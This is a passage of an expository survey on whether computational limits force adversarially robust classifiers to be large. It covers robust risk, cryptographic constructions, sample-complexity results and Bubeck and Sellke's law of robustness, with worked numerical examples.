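# Whether limited computation forces adversarially robust models to be large

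## Robust learning, model size and limits on computation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for instance messages into spam and ordinary mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers described such attacks on spam filters and malware detectors around 2004, and from 2013 they found them for neural networks that recognise images, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. Robust learning tries to train a classifier that stays right under any change within the limit.

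Robust networks seem to need many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This may be because no small model can be robust. If a small robust model does exist, why might training never produce it?

Robust models may have to be large because small ones take too long to find. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) illustrates the gap between finding an answer and checking it with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle is slow but checking a finished grid takes seconds. Similarly, a small robust model might be quick to use but impossible for any training procedure to find in a reasonable time. The procedure would then either fail or find a larger model that does the same work. In *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) proved that if one-way functions (a basic ingredient of cryptography, defined below) exist, then for certain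 specially built tasks a learner needs the larger model unless it has unlimited time. A rival explanation doesn't depend on computing time. The law of robustness, a theorem of Bubeck and Sellke from 2021, states that smoothly fitting n noisy examples with d coordinates each takes about nd parameters, however long the training runs.

### Ordinary risk and robust risk

Take a source of inputs x, a true labelling rule h and a trained model f. The ordinary risk of f is the chance that it errs on a fresh input:

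Risk(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ h(x) ]

The robust version also needs a distance d between inputs and a budget r, the furthest that the attacker may move an input. Robust risk is the chance that a fresh input has a harmful neighbour within the budget:

RobustRisk(f, r) = Pr[ there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r and f(x′) ≠ h(x) ]

Since the attacker may leave x unchanged, robust risk is never below ordinary risk. The two are equal when r = 0. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. The cryptographic constructions mostly use the Hamming distance, the number of symbols the attacker changes.

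Suppose each input is a single number. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 belong to class A, the numbers 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 belong to class B, and all ten are equally likely. A model that answers B for everything above a cutoff of 4.5 gets all ten right, so its ordinary risk is 0. Now let an attacker move each input by up to 2. The attacker can push 3 to 5 and 4 to 6, but can't push any other input across the cutoff, so the robust risk is 0.2. Moving the cutoff to 6.5 reduces the robust risk to 0, because 4 can get no higher than 6 and 9 no lower than 7. The second model is no bigger than the first, and its ordinary accuracy is the same.

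With a budget of 3, however, no model can get below 0.2. To protect the 4, a model must answer A everywhere up to 7, which leaves the 9 and the 10 unprotected. To protect the 9, it must answer B from 6 upwards, which leaves the 3 and the 4 unprotected. A model that protects neither the 4 nor the 9 also gets 0.2.

The formula above compares the model's answer with the true label of the original input, but *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) starts from a version that uses the true label of the changed input. The two versions agree as long as no change within the budget alters the true label. A budget should meet this condition anyway, because repainting a picture of a cat until it shows a dog is not an attack on the classifier.

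### Limits on data, on the learner and on the attacker

A learner receives a finite sample of labelled inputs, which may not contain enough information to identify a robust model, however much computation the learner uses. To study this limit alone, theorists consider an unbounded learner, which has no limit on running time and could test every candidate model against the data. An efficient learner receives the same data but must finish in polynomial time. If the unbounded learner succeeds at a task and every efficient learner fails, limited computation is the cause.

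The attacker's computation can be limited too. The formula for robust risk counts a harmful x′ even if nobody could find it, so it describes an unbounded attacker. To model an efficient attacker, Garg and colleagues replace the condition that x′ exists with an algorithm that must produce x′ in polynomial time. The algorithm receives the input, its true label and the model, and may draw further samples from the same source. Only the harmful changes it finds add to the risk. A model can therefore be safe against every efficient attacker even though nearly every input has a harmful neighbour within the budget.

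"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. At size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs ten thousand of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and each further unit of size doubles that number. Methods that take n¹⁰ steps also count as polynomial, though they can be too slow to use. According to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?*, an n¹⁰ method for breaking a 2,048-bit key of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, would need about 1.3 × 10³³ operations, or some 41 million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) warn in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that polynomial time is a coarse proxy for efficiency. They use it because they want broad counterexamples, but it doesn't show whether a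 training run will take a day or a year.

The corresponding term for probabilities is "negligible". Cryptographers write λ for the number that sets the scale of a problem, often the length of a secret key. A probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually drops below 1/p(λ) for every polynomial p. So 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰⁰ is not. A negligible chance of success stays negligible even if an attacker tries polynomially many times. For example, at λ = 100, an attacker whose single try works with probability 2^(−100) can make λ³ tries, or a million, and still succeed with probability below 10⁻²⁴. Because the probability only has to drop below 1/p(λ) eventually, a theorem stated in these terms covers all sufficiently large λ but gives no guarantee at any particular size.

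### What counts as the size of a model

Garg and colleagues measure model size in bits. A learner has model size p if it outputs at most 2^p different models over all the data sets it might receive. For example, a learner that always outputs one of 1,024 models has a model size of 10 bits, because ten bits are enough to specify which one, however complex each model is. Model size counts only what depends on the data and excludes any machinery that all the possible outputs share, so a model of a few bits can still perform complicated computations. The learner may output any function, not just one from a prescribed family, so a proof that efficient learners need large models does not depend on restricting the form of the model.

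A network with a million parameters at 16 bits each has a size of at most 16 million bits by this measure. The law of robustness instead counts real parameters. That count limits the number of bits only if the parameters have bounded precision, because a single real number of unlimited precision could store any number of bits. Garg and colleagues exclude that case by allowing only real numbers with bounded precision.

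The word "overparameterised" has two senses. Usually it means that a model has more parameters than training examples, often enough to memorise random labels. In the size-gap results it means that the model is larger than an unbounded learner would need. The size gap is the difference between the smallest model that an efficient learner can output for a task and the smallest that an unbounded learner can. A model can be overparameterised in one sense and not in the other. If every learner needs at least 5,000 parameters for a task, then a 5,000-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples has more parameters than examples but is no larger than the unbounded learner's. Conversely, the efficient learner that Garg and colleagues construct for their main task uses a number of examples proportional to its model size divided by its target error. When the target error is small, it uses far more examples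 than its model has bits, but the model is still much larger than the unbounded learner's.

### One-way functions and the tools that go with them

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product is slow with every publicly known classical method. IlSoftware.it reported that this was still the case in late November 2026, amid rumours of a breakthrough. Formally, an easily computed function f is one-way if every polynomial-time algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible probability of finding x or another input with the same output.

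Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) describes the candidates in use as functions that have withstood attacks so far, and notes that secure cryptography is impossible without one-way functions. A proof that they exist would also show that P differs from NP, which was still an open question as of Ya Libnan's article of 29 November 2026. Individual candidates are sometimes weakened. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the latest case, a quantum algorithm from Anthropic against structured lattices, the mathematics behind two recent encryption standards, which the company says has no practical consequences. The proofs about model size need only that some one-way function exists, so breaking any single candidate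 would not invalidate them.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random. For example, it might stretch a 100-bit seed into a string of 10,000 bits. It can then produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so an observer with unlimited time could try every seed, recognise the output, and record the whole string as its 100-bit seed. To an efficient observer the string looks like noise, in the sense that any polynomial-time test accepts generated strings and truly random ones with probabilities that differ by a negligible amount.

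In a digital signature scheme, the signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check signatures. An efficient forger who has seen one signed message has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature on a different message, though a forger with unlimited time could search until they found one.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the message can be recovered after limited corruption. For example, two numbers determine a straight line, so they can be encoded as six points on that line. If an attacker falsifies any two of the points, the original line is still the only one that passes through four of the six. The Reed–Solomon code uses polynomials instead of lines. It encodes k symbols as n symbols, and an efficient decoder corrects up to (n − k)/2 errors.

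Min-entropy measures, in bits, how hard a random string is to guess in one try. If the most likely value has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p. Ten fair coin flips have a min-entropy of 10 bits. A ten-bit string that is all zeros half the time and uniformly random otherwise has only about 1 bit, because guessing all zeros succeeds about half the time. Learning m bits about a string lowers its min-entropy by at most m, in a suitably averaged sense. So given a 300-bit model, a uniformly random 1,000-bit string still has at least 700 bits of min-entropy in that sense.

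Error-correcting codes and min-entropy need no unproved assumption, while the pseudorandom generator and the signature need only the assumption that one-way functions exist. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 how to build a generator from any one-way function, whose output can be as long as any chosen polynomial in the seed length. Naor and Yung (1989) and Rompel (1990) did the same for signatures.

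### Five explanations for classifiers that are not robust

Before asking why robust models are large, researchers asked why classifiers were not robust in the first place. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons in May 2018. A few months later Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a missing case, and Degwekar and colleagues set out all five as possible worlds:

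1. No robust classifier exists. The ten numbers above are a small instance, once the budget reaches 3. For photographs this is hard to believe as a complete explanation, because people seem to be robust classifiers with a low (if not zero) error rate.

2. Robust classifiers exist, but none of them runs efficiently. This was the missing case. Let one class consist of random n-bit strings and the other of the outputs of a pseudorandom generator with an n/2-bit seed. The outputs are so sparse that an unbounded classifier could tell the classes apart even after large changes, while an efficient one can hardly beat guessing.

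3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning one takes too much data. Schmidt and colleagues supplied the standard example, two well-separated bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier there, and a robust one takes a number of examples that grows at least as √d.

4. The data suffice, but learning takes too much computation. An unbounded learner would find the robust classifier and no efficient learner can. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn appear to have been the first to connect adversarial examples with computational limits, and they gave a task that is provably hard for a broad but restricted class of learning algorithms. The two later papers gave tasks that are hard for every efficient learner, on cryptographic assumptions.

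5. Efficient learning from modest data is possible, and nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Most work on defences proceeds in this hope. In May 2018 it had some way to go: on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best defence was right less than half the time under pixel changes of order 0.01, while ordinary classifiers scored above 95% on unchanged pictures.

For a single task with a fixed attack budget and agreed definitions of "efficient" and "accurate", at most one of these possibilities can hold, but different tasks can fall under different ones. Speech recognition could suffer from a shortage of data while image recognition lacks a good algorithm. A proof that some task is computationally hard therefore shows that the explanation is possible, but not how often it applies. The answer can also change with the attacker's budget. Degwekar and colleagues describe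 a decoding problem on strings of m bits in which, under suitable hardness assumptions, an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn when the attacker flips about 0.1√m bits. When the attacker flips 0.1m bits, no efficient robust classifier exists.

Model size is not on the list of five worlds, and it fits there a little awkwardly. If no efficient learner can succeed at a task, one could say that efficient learners need infinitely many parameters for it. Garg and colleagues set that reading aside because they want to explain large models in cases where learning does work. In their main task, an efficient learner produces a robust model in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples. This task belongs in the fifth world, where the only possible obstacle is that an efficient algorithm has not been found, although here one is already known. The difficulty is the number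 of bits in the model, which the coarse five-world classification does not measure.

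## The view that data is the limit

Training sets may be too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, started from an experiment on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training, which attacks each training picture during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked version correctly. The network learned to classify nearly all its training pictures correctly even under attack. On new pictures, its accuracy was 87% without an attack but only 47% with one. So the network had enough parameters to be robust on the pictures it had seen, and training had found suitable values for those parameters, but the robustness didn't carry over to new pictures.

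They also trained networks on random subsets of several datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer photographs than robust accuracy needed.

### One example or √d examples

Schmidt and colleagues analysed the task mentioned earlier to find out whether the extra data is unavoidable. Its two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. Class +1 is centred at an unknown vector θ of length √d, and class −1 at −θ. Each input is its class centre plus independent normal noise in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). The attacker may change every coordinate by up to r.

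The noise hides the signal in any single coordinate, but a classifier can combine evidence from all of them. Suppose d is 10,000, the number of pixels in a 100-by-100 greyscale image, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner sees one example of class +1 and uses it, including its noise, as its estimate w of θ. To classify a new input x, it multiplies each coordinate of x by the matching entry of w, adds the products and returns the sign of the total. For inputs of class +1, this total averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The classifier therefore misclassifies fewer than one input in a thousand.

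An attacker who moves each coordinate by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. That sum is about 40,700, most of it from noise, so the score falls by about 10,200 and the classifier errs on about half of all inputs. Noise in w barely hurts ordinary accuracy because its contributions to the score mostly cancel out, but the attacker can choose the signs of the changes so that nothing cancels.

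Averaging more examples reduces the noise. With 25 examples, the noise in each entry of w falls from 5 to 1, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 2,900, so almost no input is vulnerable. Averaging n examples leaves noise of σ/√n per entry, and the attack stops working once n exceeds roughly r²σ², which is proportional to r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant multiple of this many examples is enough to bring the robust risk below 1% for budgets up to 1/4.

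They also proved that no learner can do much better, even with unlimited time. Suppose the entries of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector g whose entries have a typical size of √(n/(n + σ²)). If n is much smaller than σ², these entries are small, and the attacker can subtract g from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Given only the sample, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. No classifier can do better than guessing, and the attacker doesn't need to see the model because the same change works against all of them. The attack works as long as the largest entry of g is at most r, which holds for n up to a constant times r²√d/log d.

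At d = 10,000, an ordinary classifier needs one example and a robust one needs only a handful, but the difference grows without limit as d grows. However, the task gives no reason for robust models to be large, because the robust classifier is linear, like the ordinary one, and each consists of d numbers.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second task, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with a hidden class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, and it can learn robustly from one example. Schmidt and colleagues tried a similar step on MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, and found that fixed thresholds in the network's first layer greatly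 reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The network could have learned such thresholds itself, so fixing them only reduced its capacity, and this smaller model needed less data. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are not close to black and white, thresholds made no significant difference.

The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether the answer changes under attack. A learner can reduce the stability part without labels, and doing so improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For versions of both tasks above, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that additional examples can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in accuracy on unperturbed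 inputs before it starts to shrink. A gap that persists as a data set grows is therefore weak evidence against the view that data is the limit.

### How many examples an unbounded learner needs

In their May 2018 paper, Bubeck and colleagues replied that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computation can usually find it from a moderate number of examples.

Let F be a finite family of classifiers, at least one of which has robust risk at most δ. The learner tests every member of F on the sample, counts the examples that have a harmful neighbour within the budget, and outputs the member with the lowest count. This method is robust empirical risk minimisation. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 2/3, its output has robust risk at most δ + δ′ if the number of examples n is at least a constant times

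((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · log|F|

The proof first considers a single classifier f with robust risk p. Each example either has a harmful neighbour for f or doesn't, so testing f on n examples is like tossing a biased coin n times. A Chernoff bound limits the chance that the observed fraction of examples with harmful neighbours is misleading. In one version, the probability that this fraction falls to (1 − γ)p or lower is at most exp(−γ²pn/2). By the union bound, the chance that at least one member of F gets a misleading result is at most the sum of the individual chances. That sum has |F| terms, but each term shrinks exponentially with n, so an n proportional to log|F| makes the sum small. The bound has the same form as for ordinary learning because the attacker affects the argument only through the yes-or-no result for each example.

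For instance, suppose F contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers, one of which has a robust risk of 1%, and the target is a robust risk of at most 5%. The learner collects 80,000 examples. A classifier with a robust risk above 5% fails on 2% of them or fewer with probability at most exp(−0.6² × 0.05 × 80,000/2) = e⁻⁷²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³¹³. F contains about 10³⁰¹ classifiers, so the chance that any with a robust risk above 5% does this well is below 10⁻¹¹. The classifier with a robust risk of 1% almost certainly fails on less than 2% of the examples. The learner therefore picks either that one or another with a robust risk of at most 5%.

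This learner's model takes log₂|F| = 1,000 bits, so the learner needs about 80 examples per bit. A learner with unlimited computation therefore needs few examples to learn a small robust model. But the bound does not account for running time. At 10¹⁸ classifiers a second, testing all of F would take about 10²⁸³ seconds, and each test may require a search through all the changes the attacker could make. Some tasks allow a much faster search, but the same paper's main theorem concerns a task where a broad class of algorithms has no shortcut.

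### Continuous families and generated data

Real tasks rarely have a finite list of candidates. The centre θ in the task with two clouds, for example, can vary continuously. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use a finite set of representative distributions, chosen so that every possible data distribution lies close to one of them. The learner then only has to choose among the robust classifiers for the representatives. The number of representatives needed is called the covering number, and its logarithm replaces log|F|.

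Two distributions count as close if one can be turned into the other by moving a small share of the probability any distance and the rest at most a short distance s. Moving the small share adds little to the robust risk. Because the rest moves at most s, a classifier that withstands changes of size r on the representative distribution withstands changes of size r − s on the real data.

In the task with two clouds, suppose that the entries of θ lie between −1 and 1. Rounding each entry to the nearest multiple of 0.2 moves it by at most 0.1 and leaves 11 possible values, so 11^d representatives are enough. The number of examples needed grows with the natural logarithm of this count, which is about 2.4d, so it is proportional to d. Bubeck and colleagues reach the same O(d) by treating the hard cases as essentially 2^d distributions. Averaging needs only about √d examples here, but it relies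 on the special shape of the data. Degwekar and colleagues read the general bound as showing that robustness increases the data needed by at most a factor linear in the dimension.

The same method applies to data that a neural network could generate from random noise. If the network has m weights of bounded size in ℓ layers, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order mℓ, times a further logarithm. This rules out a need for exponentially many examples. However, a generator with a million weights in ten layers makes mℓ equal to ten million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, and fewer may be enough, but it can't show that existing data sets are large enough. The data view therefore remains possible for photographs, although Bubeck and colleagues count their result as evidence against it.

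### Infinite classes

For infinite families, theorists usually measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning takes a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension v, whatever the distribution of the data. A learner can nearly match this number by choosing from the family a classifier that fits the sample.

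That recipe can fail for robust learning. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a family with v = 1 that no proper learner (one that must output a member of the family) can learn robustly, however many examples it sees. The building block is a set of points of class +1, far enough apart that no two share a neighbour within the budget. Every classifier in the family labels these points correctly but has flaws near some of them, meaning spots within the attacker's reach where it answers −1. No two classifiers share a flaw. The learner can discard classifiers with flaws near the points in its sample, but the sample contains no information about flaws near the other points, so even unlimited time doesn't help.

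Even where proper learning works, ruling out rare failures can take more examples. For any small fraction ρ, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a family of classifiers with this property. Estimating the family's best achievable robust risk takes about log(1/ρ) times as many examples when a classifier must withstand every allowed change to each input as when it may fail on a fraction ρ of them.

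Taking a majority vote of classifiers removes the obstacle. In the building block, a vote of any three classifiers is right everywhere near the points, because at most one of them can be wrong at any spot. Montasser and colleagues proved that learners that may output such votes can robustly learn every family of finite VC dimension. The building block doesn't show that robust models must be large even with unlimited computing time. Although a vote of many classifiers takes more bits to write down than a single one, the vote there is the same as always answering +1, which is simpler than any of its members.

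The 2019 proof needed a number of examples that could grow exponentially with v, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proved that a number of examples proportional to v is enough if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved the same independently and also obtained the best possible rate when the family contains no such classifier. Together, these results mean that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, in the worst case over distributions.

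Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every subset of the sample and takes a majority vote. The proof bounds its error by leaving out one example at a time and counting the q examples for which the vote of the remaining subsets fails at some neighbour. For each of these, at least half of the subsets without the example produce a classifier that is wrong at that neighbour, while every subset with the example produces one that is right there. A classifier that is wrong at one of these neighbours must therefore come from a subset without the matching example. There are so many subsets that q failures require at least 2^(q/5)/16 different patterns of mistakes. A family of VC dimension v can produce only about (eq/v)^v patterns, where e ≈ 2.718, so q is at most 60v. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, the vote fails on at most 600 of them, or 1%.

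This is consistent with the √d result. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so ordinary learning takes about d examples in the worst case. Robust learning takes only about √d examples in the task with two clouds. That seems like a lot because the ordinary version of that task is unusually easy to learn.

If a learner can access a family of classifiers only by running robust empirical risk minimisation, it may need many runs, however many examples it has. Montasser showed that some families with VC dimension v require at least 2^(v+1) − 1 runs. For v = 10 that is 2,047, whereas three runs are enough for ordinary learning. Many natural families need far fewer, and for linear classifiers the number is roughly proportional to v. But these counts treat each run as a single step. For neural networks, adversarial training is only a heuristic substitute for such a run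 and isn't guaranteed to find the most robust network in the family.

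## The view that geometry forces robust models to be large

Even with plenty of data, a learner may need a large model because no small one can fit the data smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved the law of robustness, which is that a smooth fit to n noisy labels takes about nd parameters when the inputs have d dimensions. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters should be enough, since n unknowns are usually enough to satisfy n equations. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had already conjectured this trade-off between size and smoothness for two-layer networks.

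### Smooth functions in high dimensions

The Lipschitz constant of a function f measures how steep it can get. It is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produces it:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs x, x′

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance. Suppose a classifier answers +1 where f is positive and −1 where f is negative. If f(x) = 1 and Lip(f) = 1, an attacker must move x by at least 1 to change the answer. If Lip(f) = 10, a move of 0.1 may be enough. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees that the answer is stable wherever f is far from zero, but a large one doesn't prove that typical inputs are vulnerable, because f may be steep only in regions far from most inputs.

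In high dimensions, smooth functions are nearly constant on most inputs. Take a bell-shaped cloud in which each of d coordinates has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A typical input then has length 1, and two typical inputs lie about 1.4 apart. The function that returns the first coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but with d = 100 its value is usually within 0.2 of zero. Isoperimetry is the property that every smooth function stays this close to its mean. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant at most L and every t ≥ 0,

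Pr[ |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

For the bell-shaped cloud, c is 1. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes of diameter 1 also satisfy the condition, with a c that doesn't grow with d.

### The theorem

Bubeck and Sellke consider models that output a number, labels between −1 and 1, and squared error. They assume three things:

1. The model comes from a class of functions with p real parameters. The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the output only a little.
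2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that each satisfy it.
3. The labels are noisy. Even when x is known, the label y still varies, and its average variance σ² is above zero.

σ² is the noise level. For example, suppose the true label is 1 or −1 and 10% of labels are flipped at random. The best prediction is 0.8 or −0.8, and its average squared error is 0.36, so σ² = 0.36. A model whose training error is well below 0.36 must have fitted some of the random flips.

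The theorem states that, with high probability over the sample, every function f in the class whose average squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. Take n = 10,000 examples with d = 100 coordinates each, and set ε/σ to 1. With p = 10,000 parameters, one per example, the bound is √(1,000,000/10,000) = 10. With p = 1,000,000 it is 1. That is about as low as a Lipschitz constant can go here, since a function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at another input 1.4 away already needs about 1.4.

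### Why a small class cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, and the model must match all of them exactly. Suppose f is a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before looking at the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say −1. By isoperimetry, f equals −1 at a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). With d = 100, c = 1 and L = 1, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻²². About half of the examples have the label −1, and f must equal −1 on all of them. Leaving out constants in the exponent, the probability that f fits all n examples is therefore at most exp(−nd/L²).

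A class of N such functions has N chances. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

In the example, nd is 1,000,000. If log N is 10,000 and every function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this probability is at most e^(−990,000). If the constant can be as large as 10, nd/L² falls to 10,000, which equals log N, and the bound no longer rules out a fit. So fitting the data requires L to be at least about √(nd/log N).

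A class with p real parameters contains infinitely many functions, but rounding every parameter to a fine grid changes the outputs very little. With k grid values per parameter, there are k^p rounded functions, so log N is p log k. This step requires the first condition. Larger parameters need more grid values, but polynomially large ones add only a logarithmic factor, which can grow in proportion to D for a network with D layers. If only s of the p parameters can be nonzero, log N is about s log p, which is why distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) saves at most a logarithmic factor.

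For an approximate fit, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into its expected value and its noise z. They show that if the training error is σ² − ε, the average of f(x)·z over the sample must be at least ε/4. For a fixed f, the values f(x) differ from their mean by about L/√d, so the part of this average due to f's variation is typically about σL/√(nd). The largest value among N functions is greater by a factor of about √(log N), or √p. To reach ε, σL√(p/(nd)) must therefore be at least about ε, which rearranges to the bound in the theorem.

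*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a self-contained proof with every constant explicit, and its bound includes a factor of ε/512. This factor reduces the value of 10 in the example to less than 0.02, which is no constraint. With as many parameters as examples, the proved bound exceeds 1.4 only when d is above half a million. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so better ones may be possible. For now, the law describes how size and smoothness trade off as n and d grow, but it can't give a minimum size for a particular network.

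### A smooth fit with about nd parameters

The law can't be improved much, because a simple construction nearly reaches it. Place a bump at each training input. The bump is as high as the label (or as deep, if the label is negative) and falls to zero a short distance away. The model is the sum of all the bumps:

f(x) = y₁ · g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ · g(‖x − xₙ‖)

where g(0) = 1 and g is zero beyond a fixed radius. On a unit sphere in 100 dimensions, 10,000 random points almost certainly all lie at least 0.8 apart. Bumps of radius 0.4 then never overlap, so f matches every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The model stores d coordinates and one label per example, which makes n(d + 1) = 1,010,000 numbers. The law's lower limit for a Lipschitz constant of about 1 was 1,000,000, constants aside.

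Bubeck and Sellke obtain the rest of the trade-off by storing fewer coordinates. If the model keeps only 25 of the 100 dimensions, it needs about 260,000 numbers. The stored points are then typically half as far apart, so the bumps have to be narrower and the function steeper by a factor of about 2, which matches the formula. This works as long as the model keeps at least on the order of log n dimensions.

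The law applies to every learner, whatever its computing power, because the union bound covers all functions in the class at once. Even a learner that could instantly test every setting of the parameters would find no smooth fit among small models, because with high probability there isn't one. In the bump construction, an efficient learner can build the model by storing its data, and an unbounded learner can't get by with a much smaller one. Geometry can therefore explain why robust models are large, but in this example it produces no significant size gap between the two learners' models.

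The same construction shows that a model can fit its training data smoothly without learning robustly. A new input almost certainly lies outside every bump, where the model outputs 0. The law relates a model's size to its training error and Lipschitz constant, not to its robust risk.

### When the labels have no noise

If the labels had no noise, the class might consist of a single smooth function, the true labelling rule, and no lower bound on its size could hold. Schmidt and colleagues' task with two bell-shaped clouds comes close to this case. The clouds overlap so little that an input almost determines its label, and a robust classifier needs only d numbers, however many examples the learner sees.

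*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If those errors were random flips between 1 and −1, the noise level σ² would be about 0.13. Bubeck and Sellke suggest also treating the hard part of a task as noise, with σ² standing for the error rate of reasonably good models, but the theorem doesn't justify that reading.

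They also believe that some version of the law may hold without noise. Proving it would require studying how learning algorithms behave as well as what models can represent. The computational explanation applies to this noiseless case.

An earlier result relies on a worst-case requirement instead of noise. As Bubeck and Sellke report, Gao, Cai and colleagues showed in 2019 that if a class of models can robustly fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n inputs, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. Fitting every labelling is a strong requirement, since a model that classifies photographs doesn't need to fit arbitrary labels.

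A learner can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. If it stops training once the training error reaches the noise level, the theorem gives no lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke cite early-stopping experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in 2020 as support. Following an observation by Wu and colleagues, Peter proved that fitting below the noise level requires at least on the order of nε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, even without smoothness. The law multiplies this bound by d for a model that fits below the noise level smoothly.

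### When the weights are unbounded

The parameters must also be limited in size, because a single unlimited number could encode any smooth function almost exactly. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a network with three layers, one adjustable parameter and a specially designed activation function (the fixed nonlinear step that each neuron applies). The parameter ranges up to 2^(2^d). The network correctly labels at least three quarters of up to 2^d/100 random examples, and its Lipschitz constant grows only like d^(3/2), whereas the formula would give an exponentially large one.

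The limit on weights is unnecessary for the most common two-layer networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever its weights. Such a network has about md parameters, so this bound matches √(nd/p). Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*. The proof covers piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

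Rounding the weights doesn't work here, because an unbounded range would need infinitely many grid values. Shmalo's proof therefore counts functions instead of weights. A two-layer ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet along kinks, and each kink lies on a hyperplane. Most points on a kink lie on no other kink, so nothing can cancel the change of slope there. A function with Lipschitz constant L has slopes between −L and L in any direction, so the slope can jump by at most 2L at a kink, even if the network produces that kink from one weight of a million and another of a millionth. This leaves a bounded set of possible functions, so the union bound works again.

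The argument fails for inputs on a circle, where a kink consists of two points and large kinks can nearly cancel. It also doesn't apply to smooth activations, for which much of the conjecture remains open. In the other direction, Shmalo constructs a ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits well-separated data in high dimensions with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n grows.

### Data that are less concentrated

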